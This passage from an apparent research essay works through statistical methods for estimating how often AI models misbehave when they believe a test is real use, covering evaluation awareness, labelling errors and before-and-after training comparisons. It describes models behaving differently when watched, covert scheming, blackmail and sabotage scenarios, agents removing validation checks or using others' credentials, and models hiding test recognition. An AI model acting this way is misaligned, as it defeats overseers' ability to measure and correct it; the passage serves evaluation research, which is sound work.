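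A developer could narrow the bounds by also assuming that recognising a test never makes a model behave worse. The misbehaviour rate in recognised tests is then a minimum for r₀. If the model misbehaves in 4% of the agentic tests it recognises, the lower end of the range rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, while the upper end stays at 50.5%. The assumption is risky, because all six OpenAI models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison behaved worse in the test than in real use.

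Assuming that behaviour changes gradually between similar tasks could give an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) discusses such bounds. For example, a developer might grade tests by their stakes from 1 to 10 and find that the model never believes a test above level 4 is real. At level 4, it misbehaves in 3% of the cases it believes are real. If each further level can add at most 2 percentage points, the misbehaviour rate at level 8 is at most 11%.

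The 2 points seem hard to justify. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that its tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model could behave well at every level where the developer has data and then change abruptly.

A statistical model can estimate the missing rate as a single number instead of a range. Suppose the misbehaviour rate under perceived deployment is 1% in low-stakes chat, 3% in high-stakes chat and 2% in low-stakes agentic work. If high stakes multiply the odds of misbehaviour by the same factor in both kinds of work, the rate in high-stakes agentic work is about 6%. But an agent in a high-stakes job can do things that a chatbot can't, such as sending the threatening email, so high stakes may well raise the odds more in agentic work than in chat.

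More flexible machine learning models still need assumptions. Zivich and colleagues describe fitting a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to their small sample. Depending on one setting, the forest either gives nearly the same answer as a simple model or leads to a division by zero.

### Asking a different question

Developers could also give up on R₀ and ask how the model will behave with whatever suspicions it naturally has. The UK institute points out that if tests and real use involved the same tasks, a task that made the model suspicious in a test would also do so in real use. The test would then be a reasonable guide, as long as the simulated environment didn't reveal that it was a test. Answering this question requires no overlap between beliefs, and OpenAI answers a version of it for ordinary chats by replaying conversations.

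The answer may change over time, however. A model might now suspect a test whenever somebody asks it to run safety research unsupervised, because few people use models that way. Once such jobs become common and later training data describe them, the model could start to believe they are real. Its behaviour might then change even if its dispositions had not.

*Incremental causal effects* reviews another alternative, which is to estimate what would happen if the odds of a belief shifted by a fixed factor. Say a model takes 10% of agentic tests for real use, misbehaves in 9% of those, and never misbehaves in tests it recognises. Its overall misbehaviour rate is 0.9%. Doubling the odds of perceived deployment raises the share taken for real use from 10% to about 18%, and the misbehaviour rate to about 1.6%. This calculation doesn't require overlap, because a share of zero stays at zero. It can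 suggest whether scores would get worse if tests became somewhat more convincing, but not how the model would behave on tasks it always recognises as tests.

### Which tests pass as real

Even when there are plenty of cases of a given type, the condition that there is no selection within that type may fail. Agentic tests vary, and the ones that fool a model may be milder or simpler than the rest. In the UK institute's study, for instance, the models recognised sabotage scenarios as tests far more easily than simulated ordinary coding work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in scenarios about blackmail and similar misconduct, recognition depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

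An opportunity to misbehave can reveal that a scenario is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that more capable models are better at spotting obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. An email about an executive's affair, planted to tempt the model, also looks planted, and a more tempting email may look more so.

To see what this does to the estimate, suppose that 80% of agentic tasks offer a weak temptation and 20% a strong one, in tests and in real use alike. Under perceived deployment, the model misbehaves in 2% of the weak cases and 37% of the strong ones, which averages out at the 9% used earlier. If it takes only the weak ones for real, the developer will measure 2%. Reweighting by chat and agentic work then gives

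0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.5%

instead of 5%, and nothing in the labelled cases shows that the figure is wrong.

Treating weakly and strongly tempting tasks as separate types removes this source of selection, but it leaves the strong type with no cases under perceived deployment, so the developer again has only wide bounds. More generally, broad types make overlap easy to achieve, but the cases within each type may differ in ways that affect both belief and behaviour. Narrowing the types reduces those differences but leaves more types with no cases under perceived deployment.

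Selection could also push the estimate up. When a model misses details in its input, it may miss both the signs of a test and a warning not to delete a file. The runs where it doesn't recognise the test would then include an unusual number of these errors, and r₀ would overstate how often it misbehaves when it takes in the details and still believes the task is real.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing "metacognitive" instructions, which ask the model to think about its own reasoning, from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. But those instructions may also help a model notice that a shutdown threatens its goals. Removing them might therefore make the model both believe it is deployed and misbehave less.

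OpenAI has auditor agents that repeatedly change a task and watch the model's response to find ways to make it misbehave. They have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. An auditor could likewise search for a version of a dangerous task that the model believes is real. If the model misbehaved on that version, this would show that it can misbehave when it believes a task is real. It would be weak evidence of how often this happens, because the auditor selects the attempts that work.

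### Repeated runs of one prompt

Running the same prompt many times holds the task and the temptation fixed. If the model believes the prompt is real in only some runs, the difference comes from the random sampling of its words. This seems close to an experiment that assigns the belief at random.

Test cases labelled "believes deployment" may not represent real use well, because the model forms its belief while it is deciding what to do, and the same thought can influence both. Suppose the blackmail scenario is run 100 times. In 50 runs, the model never notices that the affair gives it leverage, so it believes the inbox is real and does nothing wrong. In the other 50, it notices the leverage. The coincidence makes it suspect a test in 40 of these, and in the remaining 10 it believes the situation is real and attempts blackmail in 5. The developer therefore finds 5 attempts in the 60 runs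 labelled "believes deployment" (B = 0), a rate of 8%. In 50 of the 55 runs without an attempt, the model had missed the opportunity rather than resisted it. If the model had believed all 100 runs were real, and still attempted blackmail in half of those where it noticed the leverage, the rate would have been 25%.

Labelling the model's belief before it reads the planted email would avoid this problem, because the email could not yet have affected that belief. However, a model that believes the inbox is real at that point may stop believing this after reading the email, and the later belief is the one that matters for its decision.

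Belief may also vary less between runs than the model's remarks suggest. Aranguri measured how inclined Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. The score is the probability the model gives to that sentence, calculated by adding the sentence to the text and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. On the FORTRESS requests, the score was nearly the same in runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't. Whether a run contained such a remark explained only 0.4% of the variance in its highest score, compared with 24.9% for whether its prompt produced a remark in any of 100 runs.

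Aranguri suggests treating awareness as a property of the prompt. If belief is also a property of the prompt, a perfect measure would give nearly all runs of a prompt the same label, and few prompts would have runs with both beliefs to compare.

A better experiment would randomly vary a detail that affects belief and nothing else, such as a placeholder company name in some runs and a believable one in others. Suppose the model takes 10% of runs for real with the placeholder and misbehaves in 1% of all runs, and that with the believable name the figures are 40% and 4%. The believable name adds 30 points of perceived deployment and 3 points of misbehaviour. Perceived deployment therefore raises misbehaviour by

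3 / 30 = 10 percentage points

in the runs where the name changes the model's belief, provided that it never makes the model more suspicious. This is the method of instrumental variables, common in economics. It gives no estimate for runs that the model would recognise under either name.

It is difficult to find a detail that changes only how real a test case seems. Abdelnabi and Salem asked models to forge a transcript from either Stanford or "Test University". Stanford sounds more real, but forging its transcript would also do more harm, so a model might refuse more often for that reason alone.

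### Whether the belief has the same effect

The label "believes deployment" (B = 0) may not mean the same thing in tests as in real use, although the argument that a model learns about its setting only through its input assumes that it does. The label covers both a model that is nearly certain it is deployed and one that has doubts. Tests probably produce more of the doubtful cases, since even a convincing scenario contains some odd details. If a model misbehaves only when it is nearly certain, it will behave better in tests with this label than in real use.

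A model that believes it is deployed may also believe somebody is watching, and tests may produce that second belief more often than real use does. A developer could treat "deployed and watched" and "deployed and unwatched" as different beliefs, but would then need enough cases of each.

### Before and after safety training

Developers often need to compare two versions of a model to learn whether training has improved it. For example, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though better recognition of tests may have confounded the results.

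If o3 acted covertly only in tests it took for real, and always at the same rate, then recognition alone could explain the fall in its covert actions only if the share of tests it took for real shrank to about a thirtieth of what it was, for instance from 90% to just under 3%. It seems more likely that the training also changed what the model does when it believes a situation is real. Recognition alone could much more easily explain a fall by half.

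If the labels were perfect, a developer could compare r₀ before and after training, leaving out the tests the model recognised each time. But training may change which tests the model recognises, and the two rates would then cover different tests. Here is an invented suite of 100 tests in which training doesn't change how the model behaves when it believes it is deployed.

| Which version takes the test for real | Number of tests | Misbehaviour under perceived deployment, before and after |
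|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 5% |
| Only the untrained version | 30 | 30% |
| Neither | 30 | Unknown |

The untrained version mistakes 70 tests for real use and misbehaves in an average of 11 of them (2 of the first 40 and 9 of the other 30), so its r₀ is 16%. The trained version mistakes only the first 40 for real use, and its r₀ is 5%. The developer sees misbehaviour fall by about two-thirds, although training has only taught the model to recognise the more tempting tests as tests.

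*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) addresses the general form of this problem. Researchers often want to adjust a comparison for a variable observed after treatment begins, but the standard adjustments don't estimate causal effects. Frangakis and Rubin instead sort cases into groups, called principal strata, by the pair of values this variable would take with the treatment and without it. A case's pair is the same whichever treatment it receives, so comparing outcomes within a stratum gives a causal effect.

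*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies the idea to telecare for older people. Well-being can be compared only among survivors, and telecare might keep alive some frail people who would otherwise have died, which would make the survivors in the two arms of the trial different kinds of people. A fair comparison would include only people who would survive with or without telecare, but nobody can observe the same person under both conditions.

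An AI developer can do better, because both versions of the model can take the same test. In the table, the developer can pick out the 40 tests that both versions believe are real use, compare misbehaviour on those, and correctly find no change. Since belief can vary from run to run, this would need several runs per test and a rule such as "believes it is real use in at least 90% of runs". *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that we usually don't know which people belong to a principal stratum, and that identifying effects within one requires assumptions no real experiment could refute. Running both versions on every test largely answers these objections.

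It doesn't remove another objection from the same work, that the stratum may be small or empty and of doubtful use for decisions. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, similarly asks whether such strata are a goal or a tool. For a developer they can only be a tool, since nobody is especially interested in the tests that fool two versions of a model. Comparing only those 40 tests could also miss a real improvement. If training had cut misbehaviour from 30% to 3% in the 30 more tempting tests and changed nothing elsewhere, the comparison would still show 5% both times.

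Outsiders who have only published totals are in a worse position, closer to that of medical researchers. These outsiders know that the untrained version misbehaved in 11 of 70 tests and the trained version in 2 of 40, but not which tests these were. They could assume that training never makes a model take for real a test that it used to recognise. All 40 tests then belong to the group that fools both versions. The untrained version could have misbehaved in anywhere from 0 to 11 of those 40 tests, or 0% to 27.5%. The trained version misbehaved in 5% of them, so the effect of training could be anything from a 5-point rise to a 22.5-point fall.

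The assumption is doubtful for language models. During later training, o3 reasoned less about grading and oversight on some of OpenAI's tests and more on others. If the belief that it is being evaluated also falls on some tests and rises on others, only the trained version will mistake some tests for deployment, and the bounds will be even wider.

A developer with access to both versions could also rewrite the 30 tests that only the untrained version takes for real until the trained version takes them for real too. Those tests are the most likely to show whether training worked. Rewriting them might make the temptation weaker or stronger, but the comparison would still be fair because both versions would face the same new tests.

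## How labelling errors bias the estimates

In practice, measures mislabel some runs and so put them in the wrong group. Missed recognition, where the model recognises that it is being tested but the measure doesn't detect this, should worry developers most. The run is then counted as evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs, recognises 800 as tests and takes the other 200 for real use. It misbehaves in 16 of the recognised runs (2%) and 20 of the others (10%). Assume those 200 are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, so the developer wants to know the 10% rate. The measure of the model's belief has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and its errors are unrelated to how the model behaves.

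| Label | Recognised as a test | Taken for real | Runs with this label | Expected misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believes test" | 640 | 20 | 660 | 14.8 | 2.2% |
| "Believes deployment" | 160 | 180 | 340 | 21.2 | 6.2% |

The developer can't see the second and third columns. Only 180 of the 340 runs labelled "believes deployment" are labelled correctly, a purity of 53%. The estimate is therefore 6.2% instead of 10%, and the gap between the two groups is 4.0 percentage points instead of 8.

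### A mixture of two rates

Write u for the purity of the "believes deployment" group, and v for the share of the "believes test" group in which the model does believe it is in a test. If the errors are unrelated to behaviour, the rates in the two groups are

rate when L = 0: u · r₀ + (1 − u) · r₁

rate when L = 1: (1 − v) · r₀ + v · r₁

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (u + v − 1) · (r₀ − r₁)

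Here u is 0.529 and v is 640/660, or 0.970, so the true gap of 8 points shrinks by a factor of 0.499.

Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness*, derive the same mixture for faulty vaccination records, where being vaccinated corresponds to recognising a test and falling ill to misbehaving. They correct an earlier paper's formulas, which omitted the division by group size. In the example, that error would turn 6.2% into 2.1%, because the 21.2 cases of misbehaviour would be divided by all 1,000 runs instead of by the 340 runs in the group.

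Labelling errors bias the estimate of r₀ towards r₁, whichever of the two is higher. If the model misbehaved in 10% of recognised runs and 2% of the others, as might happen if it is careless when it thinks nothing is real, the same labelling errors would raise the estimate of r₀ from 2% to 5.8%. This is the average effect, and as Baum and colleagues point out, random error can push a single estimate in either direction. With 340 runs, the standard error of the 6.2% estimate is about 1.3 percentage points.

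Imperfect sensitivity biases the estimate more than imperfect specificity does here. Raising the specificity from 0.9 to 1 would only move the estimate from 6.2% to 6.4%. Raising the sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 instead would make the estimate exactly right, because no recognised runs would be left in the "believes deployment" group. Recognised runs outnumber the others four to one, so mislabelling even a small share of them can fill much of that group with recognised runs. The human review of flagged transcripts in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* therefore addresses false positives, which matter less here than missed recognitions.

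Purity also depends on how many runs the model takes for real. With the same sensitivity and specificity, purity would be 82% if the model took half the suite for real, and 19% if it took 5% for real. The estimates would be 8.5% and 3.5%, even though neither the model's behaviour under each belief nor the quality of the measure had changed. More convincing tests therefore give developers more of the runs they want and make the labels more trustworthy.

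### From AUROC to purity

The best probe in the experiment with the § sign had a median AUROC of about 0.66. An AUROC doesn't determine sensitivity and specificity, but the pair of equal-width bell curves from signal detection theory connects them. If the average scores of recognised runs and the rest are d standard deviations apart, and the threshold lies halfway between them, then

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

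sensitivity = specificity = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. An AUROC of 0.66 gives a d of 0.58, and a sensitivity and specificity of 61%. In the running example, the "believes deployment" group would contain about 123 runs that the model took for real and 308 that it recognised. Its purity would be 28.5%, when picking runs at random would give 20%.

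| AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity | Purity | Estimate of r₀ (true value 10%) | Measured gap (true value 8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 61% | 28.5% | 4.3% | 1.2 points |
| 0.80 | 72% | 40% | 5.2% | 2.5 points |
| 0.95 | 88% | 64% | 7.1% | 4.9 points |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 8.6% | 6.5 points |

A purity of 90% would take an AUROC of about 0.997. An AUROC of 0.95 would look excellent in most papers on test recognition, yet more than a third of the runs it labelled "believes deployment" would be recognised tests. (The 0.66 is for predicting §, so the probe could be better or worse than this at detecting belief.)

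### Drift that looks like successful training

Training can change how often the measure errs as well as what the model does, so the bias may differ between two versions of a model. A constant bias would do limited harm to a comparison between them.

Suppose the specificity is 1 and the model's beliefs and behaviour stay the same, but training lowers the measure's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.2. Before training, the "believes deployment" group contains the 200 runs taken for real and 160 recognised runs, with a misbehaviour rate of 23.2/360 = 6.4%. After training, it contains the same 200 runs taken for real but 640 recognised runs, and the rate is 32.8/840 = 3.9%.

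The developer would see misbehaviour under "perceived deployment" fall by well over a third. The share of runs with that label would rise from 36% to 84%, so the tests would seem to have become more convincing to the model. The developer could conclude that both the model and the evidence have improved, when the measure has got worse. The unchanged overall misbehaviour rate of 3.6% is a clue to the mistake, but the clue would seldom be this clear, because real training would usually change that rate too.

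Drift can also reverse the apparent effect of training or hide a real success. If training raised r₀ from 10% to 12% while the sensitivity fell in the same way, the estimate would still drop, from 6.4% to 4.4%. If training halved r₀ from 10% to 5% while the sensitivity rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimate would barely change, from 3.9% to 3.7%.

Labelling errors can still bias the estimate even if we subtract the change in the "believes test" group to remove whatever training did to all runs alike. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) proves that it can understate an effect, or even give it the wrong sign, when some cases are in the wrong group.

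A measure based on what the model writes could easily drift, because a model can stop mentioning tests that it still recognises. This drift would have little effect on the estimates when the measured rates are as low as the 11.0% and 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If both models recognised 80% of tests and behaved like the model in the example, the estimates would be 3.8% and 3.6%. Both are close to the overall rate because the label would miss most cases of recognition and so barely separate runs with recognition from runs without it.

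Measures based on questioning the model can also lose accuracy. *EvalDetectBench* reports that questions calibrated on one family of models detected awareness less well in other families, with AUROC up to 0.08 lower. In the bell-curve model, a drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.87 would cut purity from 64% to 48% and the estimate from 7.1% to 5.8%.

Good evidence shows that a judge's error rates differ between models, though it comes from marking exam answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large's marks put it 12.7 points lower. This judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from wrong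 ones.

Correcting both models' estimates with one shared set of error rates made the result worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler shows that the bias from sharing error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. On maths questions, the two models were almost level and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma about 9 points behind. A developer who checked a judge on one version of a model and reused the error rates for the next version would risk the same bias.

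### Errors that depend on behaviour

We have assumed so far that the measure is equally likely to miss recognition whether or not the model misbehaved. That seems unlikely when the measure is based on the model's written remarks, because a model that refuses a task may cite the test as its reason. A model that sabotages a task has no refusal to explain, and may have a reason not to mention the test.

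A model's remarks about being tested seem to depend on its refusals. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic attributed the difference more to a rise in refusals, and a change in how the model words them, than to any large change in how it reasons about tests.

The table applies three patterns of stated recognition to the running example. In all three, the model never mentions a test in a run it believes is real.

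| Recognised runs that mention the test | Rate without a remark | Rate with a remark | Gap (true value 8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, whatever the behaviour | 6.4% | 2.0% | 4.4 points |
| None of those with misbehaviour, 80% of the others | 9.7% | 0.0% | 9.7 points |
| All of those with misbehaviour, 80% of the others | 5.6% | 2.5% | 3.1 points |

In the second pattern, all 16 recognised runs with misbehaviour join the "believes deployment" group, which then has 36 cases in about 373 runs. The resulting estimate of 9.7% is close to the true 10% only by coincidence. If the model misbehaved in 8% of recognised runs instead of 2%, the same pattern would give an estimate of 20%. If it misbehaved in 2% of all runs regardless of what it believed, the estimate would be 5.4% and the gap 5.4 points, even though recognition had no effect. A developer could wrongly conclude from such data that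 the model hides its bad behaviour from testers.

The third pattern fits a model that misbehaves because "none of this is real", as some Claude agents apparently did when they attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. The model's remarks keep misbehaviour in tests it recognised out of the "believes deployment" group, so the estimate is lower than it would be with unrelated errors.

Simulations in medical research also show that the bias can go in either direction. In *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018) let errors in vaccination records depend on whether a person had fallen ill. The vaccine's estimated effectiveness could then be too high or too low, sometimes by a very large amount. In their whooping cough scenario, where 95% of children were vaccinated, missed vaccinations among healthy children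 biased the estimate most. When a model recognises most of a test suite, the equivalent error is missing that recognition in runs where the model behaves well. These runs dilute the group labelled as unrecognised, and a reviewer looking for misbehaviour would have little reason to read them.

Labelling errors may depend less on the model's behaviour if the labels come from activations recorded before it acts. But if an alarming prompt both triggers the activation reading and makes the model refuse, the errors will still be correlated with behaviour.

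### Correcting with known error rates

If a developer knows how often the measure errs, arithmetic can undo the bias. The method goes back to Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which points out that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For test recognition, with s as the share of runs labelled "believes test", their formula is

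share recognised = (s + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.80, which is the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to judge models and estimates the error rates from cases where the right answer is known.

Baum and colleagues extend the correction to the rates within each group. Let a be the share of all runs that show misbehaviour and have the label "believes deployment" (2.12% in the example), and c the share that show misbehaviour and have the label "believes test" (1.48%). Their formulas for r₀ and for the true share recognised combine into

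r₀ = (sensitivity · a − (1 − sensitivity) · c) / (sensitivity − s)

which gives (0.8 × 2.12% − 0.2 × 1.48%) / (0.8 − 0.66) = 10%. The specificity cancels out, so a developer who wants only r₀ needs to know only how often the measure detects true recognition.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. A developer who assumed a sensitivity of 0.9 would get 7.3%, and one who assumed 0.7 would get 26%. A value below 0.66 would be impossible, because it would imply that the model recognised more than 100% of the runs. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such impossible results can at least expose a wrong assumption.

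Even if the sensitivity is known exactly, the correction amplifies chance variation. With 1,000 runs in the running example, the corrected r₀ has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. With an AUROC of 0.66, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, and the interval would run from zero to well over 20%. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the measure contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

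The error rates are themselves estimates. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty came from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

That study at least had a laboratory test to show who was infected. Baum and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of the Finnish vaccination register by comparing it with a survey. Among people in their seventies, 51% were vaccinated according to the register and 64% according to the survey, so the register's sensitivity was about 80%. Correcting for this raised the estimated effectiveness of a flu vaccine from 20% to 24%, but there is no comparable survey of a model's beliefs.

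A developer could estimate the measure's sensitivity by telling the model that it is being tested, so that its belief is known, and calculating the share of these runs that the measure flags. But a belief that comes from an open announcement is probably easier to detect than an unstated suspicion that an inbox is staged, so this would overstate the sensitivity. If the estimated sensitivity were 0.9 but the true figure for realistic tests were 0.8, the correction would only bring the estimate to 7.3%. Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must apply to the cases under study, and say that the lack of suitable information about these rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

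### Two measures without a known answer

Some methods estimate the error rates from disagreements between measures, without any cases where the truth is known. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) apply two tests to the same people in two populations, one with more disease than the other. Each population yields four counts, one for each combination of positive and negative results, and three of these are free once the total is fixed. The two populations therefore give six numbers for estimating six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of sick people in each population. One population alone would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

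Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections, close to the miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3% that an earlier study found in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* reviews methods of this kind and shows that, under certain conditions, they can also estimate relative risks, such as how many times more often a model misbehaves under one belief than under the other.

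For test recognition, the two measures could be a judge model and an activation reading. The two populations could be a crude test suite and a realistic one, or misbehaving and well-behaved runs. In the running example, the model recognised the test in 44% of the misbehaving runs and 81% of the well-behaved ones, and recovering those two shares would be enough to calculate r₀.

One of the method's two strong assumptions is that each measure has the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful if the populations are a crude and a realistic test suite, since a probe that responds to exam formats would be more accurate on the crude one. If the populations are misbehaving and well-behaved runs, the assumption excludes errors that depend on the model's behaviour, which are the errors a developer has most reason to worry about.

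Second, among runs with the same true belief, an error by one measure must not make an error by the other more or less likely. Hui and Walter think this assumption is reasonable for tests based on unrelated evidence, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A judge and an activation reading use more closely related evidence, because the model's activations produce the text that the judge reads.

With six numbers and six unknowns, there is also no data left to test these assumptions, so the calculation can fit perfectly and still be wrong. A third population or a third measure would help, because it adds more counts than unknowns. The calculation also has a second solution, in which "believes test" and "believes deployment" trade places. Choosing between the two solutions requires knowing that a measure does better than chance. The Nemotron probe that ranked prompts in the wrong order shows that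 this isn't always safe to assume.

### A capture-recapture estimate for Mythos Preview

Ecologists use a simpler method to count animals they can't see. Suppose someone catches 68 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 11 fish contains 3 with marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 27% of the fish in the lake have marks, so the lake holds about 250 fish (68 / 0.27).

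The same calculation applies to Anthropic's readings of Mythos Preview's activations. They indicated recognition in 6.8% of audit turns, the model stated recognition in 1.1%, and both happened in 0.3%. The estimated share of turns with recognition is then

6.8% × 1.1% / 0.3% ≈ 25%

The two measures together detected recognition in only 7.6% of turns, so both would have missed it in about 17% of all turns. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total could be anywhere from about 21% to 30%, because the 0.3% is rounded to one decimal place.

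The method also assumes, probably wrongly, that every flag is a true case of recognition. In real use, the readings flagged about 0.3% of turns, and subtracting false alarms at that rate would lower the estimate only slightly, to 24%. But Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes situations, which make up much of its audits. If half of the 6.8% were false alarms and none of those coincided with a remark, the estimate would fall to about 12%.

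The method also assumes that the readings catch unstated recognition as often as stated recognition, which they caught 27% of the time. If unstated recognition is fainter and the readings caught it only half as often, the share of turns with recognition would be about 49%. The 27% could also be too low, because some suspicions may have arisen only after the reading. If the readings caught unstated recognition at twice that rate, the share would be about 13%.

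If a developer labelled every turn without a flag or a remark "believes deployment", including the turns that Anthropic classed as unclear, the purity would be about 81% with the basic estimate, 55% if the true share were 49%, and 94% if it were 13%. We can't tell from the published percentages which figure is closest. Anthropic's separate probe could in principle serve as a third measure, but it uses the same model's activations, so it may well be wrong on the same turns as the readings.

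### Stricter thresholds and bounds

A developer who can't correct the labels can set a stricter threshold, counting a run as "believes deployment" only if its score is very low. In the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.95, suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the group includes only half of the runs that the language model took for real. In the running example, the group then contains 100 of those runs and 8 that the language model recognised as tests. The group's purity rises from 64% to 93%, and the estimate rises from 7.1% to 9.4%.

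A stricter threshold helps much less when the measure is weak. With an AUROC of 0.66, the same rule gives a purity of 31%. A threshold that admits only 5% of the runs the model took for real would leave about 20 of the 1,000 runs, and half of those would still be tests the model had recognised. The calculation also relies on the tails of the bell curves, where the shape of actual scores is hardest to know.

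Even a group with no mislabelled runs may be unrepresentative. The runs with the lowest scores could be those with the plainest tasks or the weakest temptation, which is the same selection problem that arises with perfect labels.

The remaining option is to report a range, and Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction with every plausible value of the error rates. If a developer could defend a sensitivity of at least 0.7, r₀ in the running example would lie between 6.2% and 26%. The lower end is the uncorrected estimate, which is right only if the measure misses no recognition.

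That range still assumes that the errors are unrelated to behaviour. Without this assumption, r₀ could be anywhere from 0% to 18%, even if the overall sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. It would be 0% if all 36 cases of misbehaviour came from recognised runs, and 18% if they all came from the 200 runs that the model took for real. The upper limit is the overall misbehaviour rate of 3.6% divided by the 20% of runs taken for real, so the labels on individual runs affect it only through the estimate of that 20%.
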